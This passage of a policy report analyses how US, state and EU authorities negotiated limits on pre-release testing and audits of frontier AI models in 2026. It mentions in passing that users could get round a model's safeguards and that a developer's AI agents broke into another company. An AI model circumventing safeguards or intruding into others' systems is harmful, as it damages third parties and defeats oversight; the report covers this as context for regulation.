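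The main drawback that firms cite is the risk to their secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that even an auditor who can only query a model may be able to work out some of its design, extract training data or train a rival model on its answers. The auditor can also use the same access to look for ways around the model's safeguards. Giving auditors more queries instead of access to the model's internals therefore also carries risks for the firm. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also propose AI tools that summarise documents too sensitive to share. The errors in the Hugging Face investigation are a reason to be careful with such tools, especially if the company supplies them.

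Delay is also a burden when an audit has to finish before a release. METR's report covered only seven questions, yet it was published four weeks after the first visit to OpenAI. A deadline would help a firm racing its competitors, but it may also reduce what the auditors find. In the earlier example, a deadline lowered the audit burden from 10 to 7. If the auditors then catch only half of the violations, the regulator has to audit twice as often, and the firm's total burden from testing honestly at the floor rises from 3 to 3.4. The firm gains from the deadline only if the auditors still catch more than 70 per cent of violations, so it has good reason to get its records ready before they arrive.

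## Limits on testing and audits negotiated with AI developers

### The executive order of June 2026 (voluntary)

In May 2026 the White House drafted an order under which federal agencies could examine the most advanced AI models for up to 90 days before release. President Trump called off the signing planned for 21 May. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes him as saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. On 2 June Trump signed a version that allows up to 30 days.

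The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this with the help of a classified test of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, on terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. By its own terms, this part of the order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance, so on paper any developer can refuse. The government tests the model rather than auditing the developer's tests, but the burden on the developer is much the same.

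David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, had lobbied against the earlier draft. He called the change to 30 days a "game changer", The Indian Express reports, because developers could run the review alongside their other pre-release work without delaying the release. So 30 days might satisfy even people who had asked for 14, since a review that runs in parallel with the developer's own preparations delays the release only by the number of days it outlasts them. The table shows the delay in days for some illustrative cases.

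| Developer's own preparations | 14-day review | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 | 16 | 76 |
| 30 days | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 45 days | 0 | 0 | 45 |

A review shorter than 30 days helps only developers that can get ready in under 30 days. A 90-day review would delay every developer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, notes that 90 days is longer than a product cycle, so the next model could be ready before the review of the last one ended.

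Sacks described a second concession. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes him as saying that the participants in his discussions had agreed to cover only models with a large jump in hacking ability, not every new version. The 30-day limit makes each review less of a burden, and this concession would also make reviews rarer. But the understanding isn't in the order, which leaves the threshold to the agencies. Because the benchmarking process is classified, a developer can't easily check whether the agencies are keeping to the understanding.

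The 30-day limit binds the government very little. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, welcomed the shorter period but pointed out that the order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for the government to give its views on which "trusted partners" may have the model early. The 30 days also end with the release to those partners, so the public may wait longer. By its own terms, the order creates no right enforceable against the government. If the agencies kept a model for 60 days, the developer could complain or stop cooperating, but it couldn't rely on the order in court.

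Anthropic called the order an important step and said it looked forward to helping the White House carry it out. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also welcomed it. Mowshowitz saw no other corporate statements, and neither company mentions the 30 days in the passages he quotes.

Some people who usually favour regulation approved of the lighter approach. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, supported testing and welcomed the order's attempt to avoid compulsory licensing, though he warned against using the scheme to punish companies. Senator Mark Warner praised the decision to have the NSA run classified tests and said he would watch for political pressure on firms to change their products. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the order was a mistake. He asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer,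 and objected that researchers without security clearance wouldn't know whether the rules covered their work.

### Ball's case that the scheme became compulsory

When Trump signed the order, Ball argued that it would amount to compulsory licensing. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 26 June 2026), he wrote that events had proved him right, citing the government's treatment of two developers.

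The first was Anthropic, whose model Mythos 5 could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. In June it released Fable 5, a public version with stronger safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department put export controls on both models. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* explains that Anthropic had to disable them for customers worldwide to be sure of complying. A warning from Amazon that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards reportedly triggered the controls. Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records that the department withdrew them on 30 June. According to *Fable 5 Returns*, a column by the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed as conditions of Fable 5's return to search for security flaws of its own, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

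The second was OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites a report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, and the model became public the next day.

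The order's clause against licensing didn't prevent any of this, because it says only that *this section* of the order authorises no licensing. Export controls rest on other laws, which the government remained free to use. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether export or sanctions law squarely supported the directive. But Fable 5 was offline for only 19 days, and a court case could easily have taken longer, so even a doubtful power gave the government a strong position.

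Officials saw the episode differently. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that one told Politico the controls were a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. Sacks, who had opposed a longer review, supported the controls. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 without its safeguards too dangerous for public release. If users could easily remove Fable 5's safeguards, the government had a serious reason to act, though how serious depends on what the model would do without them. Steptoe writes that in the case behind the order, the model identified flaws in code and, in one instance, showed how someone could exploit a flaw.

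Ball had an interest in the outcome when he wrote the essay of 26 June. He had announced on 18 June, in *That Untravell'd World* (Ball, 2026), that he would join OpenAI, one of the developers concerned, in July. But he had made the same argument at the beginning of June, and others with different loyalties agree. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) describes "essentially a licensing regime" with rules that officials seemed to be inventing as they went. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reaches the same conclusion, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

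The two cases show how much a developer could lose by resisting a request, and any other developer would take that into account. The events of June therefore raised what this report calls the refusal loss, even though the terms of the voluntary scheme stayed the same. The cases don't prove that the government would punish a developer for staying out of the framework, because it didn't exist yet and neither developer had refused a 30-day review under it.

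### The unpublished August framework (voluntary)

The agencies finished the framework by the order's deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August the government presented the framework to those three and to Meta, Nvidia and others. Nolan writes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The White House has kept the text private, so what is known about its terms comes from unnamed sources.

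Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that developers would keep a model in a high-security environment during the 30-day review, log who used it and limit their employees' access to it. These terms weaken Sacks's argument, because a review adds no delay only if the developer can continue its own preparations during it. If the limits on access prevented half of that work, a developer with 30 days of preparations would still have 15 days' work left when the review ended. Officials also encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. Developers then avoid handing over unfinished models, but they have little time to fix anything the government finds.

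The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Meta and Nvidia have both published such models, so the exclusion may have helped to win them over. In June, *The Once and Future Fable 4* quoted a claim that Meta was the only large developer still refusing voluntary review and that the administration was pressing it to agree. Meta had joined the talks by August, but this pressure could explain the change as well as the exclusion could.

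The exclusion also gives developers an incentive to publish their models openly to avoid the review, and nobody can recall a model once others have copies. This gap matters little as long as open models are less capable than the ones under review, but it would matter a great deal if a developer openly published a model with the hacking ability of Mythos 5.

Secrecy makes the limit less useful to developers who weren't at the meeting. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that companies need public criteria to decide whether to take part. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, says that a developer has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered, because the benchmark is classified. The government can also help choose who gets early access, which makes taking part commercially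 valuable. There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because publishing it would show hostile states what American agencies look for and let developers train their models to pass it. Those reasons don't apply to the 30-day limit or the confidentiality terms, which the government could publish without revealing any test questions.

### Testing agreements with CAISI (voluntary)

Developers had accepted government testing before Trump signed the order. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements cover evaluations before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's instructions.

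Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. The announcement mentions no limit on the length or number of tests, and says the agreements leave room to respond as AI advances.

The three new signatories therefore accepted a good deal of scrutiny with no publicly known cap. They may have had private assurances. They could also stop cooperating, which protects a developer about as well as a formal cap if leaving does it little harm. Leaving looked more harmful after the export controls in June. The renegotiation also shows the risk of relying on such terms, because an agreement with one administration may not survive the next.

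### The American AI Security Act (bill)

A bill in the House of Representatives would make the review compulsory. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a Republican. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and after any substantial modification, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. This is closer to an audit than the June order is, because the NSA could compare the developer's test results with its own.

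The review would last 30 days and could be extended once by 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

That last provision is a much stronger limit than anything in the June order, because a developer can enforce the deadline without going to court. It would also give the NSA a reason to hire enough staff, because the agency would lose its influence over the release if its review were too slow.

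But the limit applies only to time, so an agency running late could issue broad recommendations on the last day that might take the developer months to carry out. A right to challenge unreasonable recommendations would matter more to such a developer than a shorter deadline. Frequent changes to a model would also add to the burden. A developer that made a substantial modification every 60 days would have a model under review half the time, or all the time if the NSA always used its extension. The definition of "substantial" could therefore matter as much as the number of days.

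In New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*, Gottheimer defends the bill as a way to deploy AI safely, not to stop it. He also argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Critics of the 90-day draft would probably say that 60 days is still too long in a race with China. Under the illustrative figures above, a 60-day review would delay a developer with 30 days of preparations by another 30 days.

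The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

### Federal audits in exchange for limits on state law (draft and bill)

Congress can also offer developers relief from other rules. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years.

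For a developer, the freeze on state laws could be worth more than a cap on audits. Suppose three states each impose duties that cost it 2 million a year. If a federal regime replaced all three, the developer would accept one costing up to 6 million a year more than it otherwise would. A court can also enforce the freeze, because a developer sued under a frozen state law could cite the federal statute in its defense. But the freeze would end after three years. If the federal audits continued and the states then legislated again, the developer would face both.

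People outside the negotiations would bear the risk of this concession. If the federal audits proved weak, the states couldn't make up for them during the freeze. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release. Ball, who opposed the June order, defends the principle, arguing that developing the most advanced models is plainly interstate commerce and that the federal government usually displaces state law when it takes charge of a matter of national security.

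An agreement to audit twice a year limits the number of audits as well as requiring them. A developer that releases six models a year would have one in three audited if each audit covered only the latest model. That rate is far above the minimum of one in ten in the running example, but it would deter the developer only if the auditor chose releases at random instead of auditing on known dates.

Trahan argues that the federal government can't verify every model itself. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, she proposes accrediting private organisations to work inside the developers and call in enforcers when a company falls short. The later FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) also provides for independent audits. Restrepo (*The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026) writes that the Act could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI. The Act is still a bill, and the Center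 for American Progress calls it an early attempt.

OpenAI supported federal rules from early June. Its proposal would build a federal framework from recent and pending state laws in California, New York and Illinois, an approach that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls "reverse federalism". According to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), OpenAI would accept mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models before release, but would not accept the government deciding whether a company may deploy them.

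OpenAI asked for a limit on what the government may do with the results. A developer has reason to care more about this than about the length of a test, because a 30-day evaluation delays a release by at most 30 days, while a veto could block it entirely. Gottheimer's bill would exceed this limit, because deployment would generally depend on following the NSA's recommendations. The objection to OpenAI's position is that a government that found a serious danger would have to rely on other laws to stop the release. That is roughly what happened to Fable 5, with less warning than a formal procedure would have given.

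### Inviting auditors in (voluntary)

In September some developers offered outsiders more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so. New Jersey 101.5 reports that this includes desks, access badges and company laptops. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

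Standing access of this kind goes well beyond METR's six days at OpenAI. Evaluators who are always there can follow up on something odd without negotiating another visit, and a developer would find it harder to prepare for them. But a company that grants access voluntarily can also withdraw it, so the promise is most valuable if the company keeps it after the evaluators' first embarrassing finding.

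On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord against a company, so the companies didn't need a legal cap on the auditor's work to protect themselves. How much an auditor could find would depend on its contract with each company.

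### State laws (in force or enacted)

States have moved faster than Congress. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A version of its successor, SB 53, included yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed them before passing the bill. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers.

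Removing the audit duty goes further than any cap, and the modest fines make the removal matter more. SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the running example, honest testing costs 2 million and the floor on the audit probability is *c*/*F*, so a penalty of 1 million would put the floor at 2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the fine alone couldn't deter the firm even if the state audited every release. Bad publicity adds to the penalty, and a developer that sells to cautious businesses might fear it far more than the fine. But the state would still need to find out about the violation, which without audits depends largely on employees and accidents.

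Defenders of the slimmer law can say that it passed, while the vetoed bill protected nobody, and that a duty to publish a framework gives employees and journalists something to compare the company's conduct with. There was little agreement on what an audit of an AI model should contain. That is a fair argument for delaying the audit requirement but a weaker one for dropping it, because a fixed starting date would have given auditors and companies a reason to work out the methods.

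New York's RAISE Act has been signed, but as of December 2026 its duties don't yet apply. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to a summary Mondaq published in April 2026. The Great American AI Act would have frozen state laws on AI development while they were still new, which helps explain why the two kinds of concession became linked.

### The EU's code of practice (a voluntary code under a law in force)

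By contrast, the European Union passed its AI Act first and then offered easier terms to developers that signed a code. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. ComplianceHub (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

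Fines this large greatly lower the audit floor. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, 3 per cent is €300 million. If testing cost €2 million and the Commission were certain to collect the maximum fine, the floor would be an audit rate below 1 per cent. Actual fines are likely to be lower and audits miss some violations, but the Commission can still agree to far larger cuts in audit frequency than California can.

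The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. In guidelines from the same month, the Commission said that it would focus on whether signatories follow the code. It said that companies that don't sign may get more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models, because the Commission will know less about how they comply. It also said that it might take a signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. For the first year, it said, it would work with signatories that hadn't yet implemented everything and not treat them as having broken their commitments.

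The Commission's guidelines are the closest thing in AI regulation to a published reduction in audits for signatories, though they don't say how many requests a signatory can expect. They bind the Commission somewhat more than the June order binds the American government. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), a competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission can't depart from its own published guidelines in a particular case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. A signatory that got as many requests as everyone else could at least argue that the Commission had departed from its guidelines.

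Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code. Meta declined, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act if it sells in the EU, so refusing the code risked only closer scrutiny. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright. The safety chapter includes outside evaluation of models, with exceptions, so auditing was evidently not what xAI objected to. Both companies cared more about avoiding commitments they disliked for reasons other than auditing than about the promise of less scrutiny.

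Light scrutiny also depends on developers reporting what goes wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about which incidents the Act covers may be part of the reason, and it recommends reading the duty to report more broadly and strengthening incentives to report voluntarily. Although that uncertainty is a fair excuse for a developer, a regulator that has promised to ask signatories fewer questions still needs those reports.

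### Why developers accepted

The limits on testing came alongside other favours, threats and accidents, so it is hard to tell which of them persuaded developers. The order of events rules out some explanations. In the table, "possible" means only that the timing fits.

| What developers did in 2026 | Shorter review | Relief from state laws | Incidents of the summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed CAISI agreements (May) | No | No | No |
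| Welcomed the executive order (June) | Possible | No | No |
| OpenAI backed compulsory evaluations (June) | Possible | Possible | No |
| Agreed to the framework (August) | Possible | No | Possible |
| Promised access to outside evaluators (September) | No | No | Possible |

There is good evidence that shortening the review made a difference, but it mostly concerns officials. Trump refused to sign the draft with a 90-day review and signed the one with a 30-day review, which Ball described as the only major difference. Sacks publicly changed his position and gave the shorter period as the reason. The known statements from developers are much less specific. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing before the cut, and no developer is known to have rejected 90 days and then accepted 30. The concession may have mattered most because it removed opposition inside the government,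 which is still useful to a regulator that wants a scheme to exist.

The June order offers no relief from state laws, so a desire for relief can't explain support for it. That motive better explains OpenAI's support for a federal statute. But OpenAI proposed copying the state laws into federal law, so its main gain from a statute would be a single set of rules rather than lighter ones.

The summer's incidents came too late to affect the agreements in May and June, but they could well have influenced the later promises. Amodei cited the attack on Hugging Face when he called for outside evaluators. A developer whose agents have just broken into another company needs to reassure people, so it might accept auditors without any cap.

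Every step in the table came before the congressional elections of November 2026, so a change of control in Congress can't have caused any of them, though developers may have expected such a change and settled early. In an assessment quoted by hightechir, the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that American developers would join the voluntary scheme, if only to forestall stricter rules later. That motive doesn't depend on who wins an election, and it would lead a developer to favor a voluntary scheme whether the review lasted 30 days or 45.

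The timing best supports coercion as the explanation for August. Between June, when Meta was reportedly holding out, and the meeting at the White House, the government had taken one developer's best model offline and delayed another's launch. Fortune mentions a Financial Times report that officials and developers were working on standards that would let a company reasonably expect no objection to its release. After June, even a developer that had disliked the 30-day limit in May would have found a known procedure with that limit more attractive than an unknown one.

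Such a dispute ended differently in India, where the government backed down. In March 2024 the IT ministry told AI platforms to seek permission before launching "under-testing, unreliable" services. The ministry first said the advisory applied only to significant platforms, not start-ups. Nasscom, the industry's main lobby group, asked it to narrow the scope, drop the need for permission and stop requiring reports on compliance. Two weeks after issuing the advisory, the ministry withdrew the permission requirement entirely, The Indian Express reports. The industry therefore did not have to settle for a shorter review.
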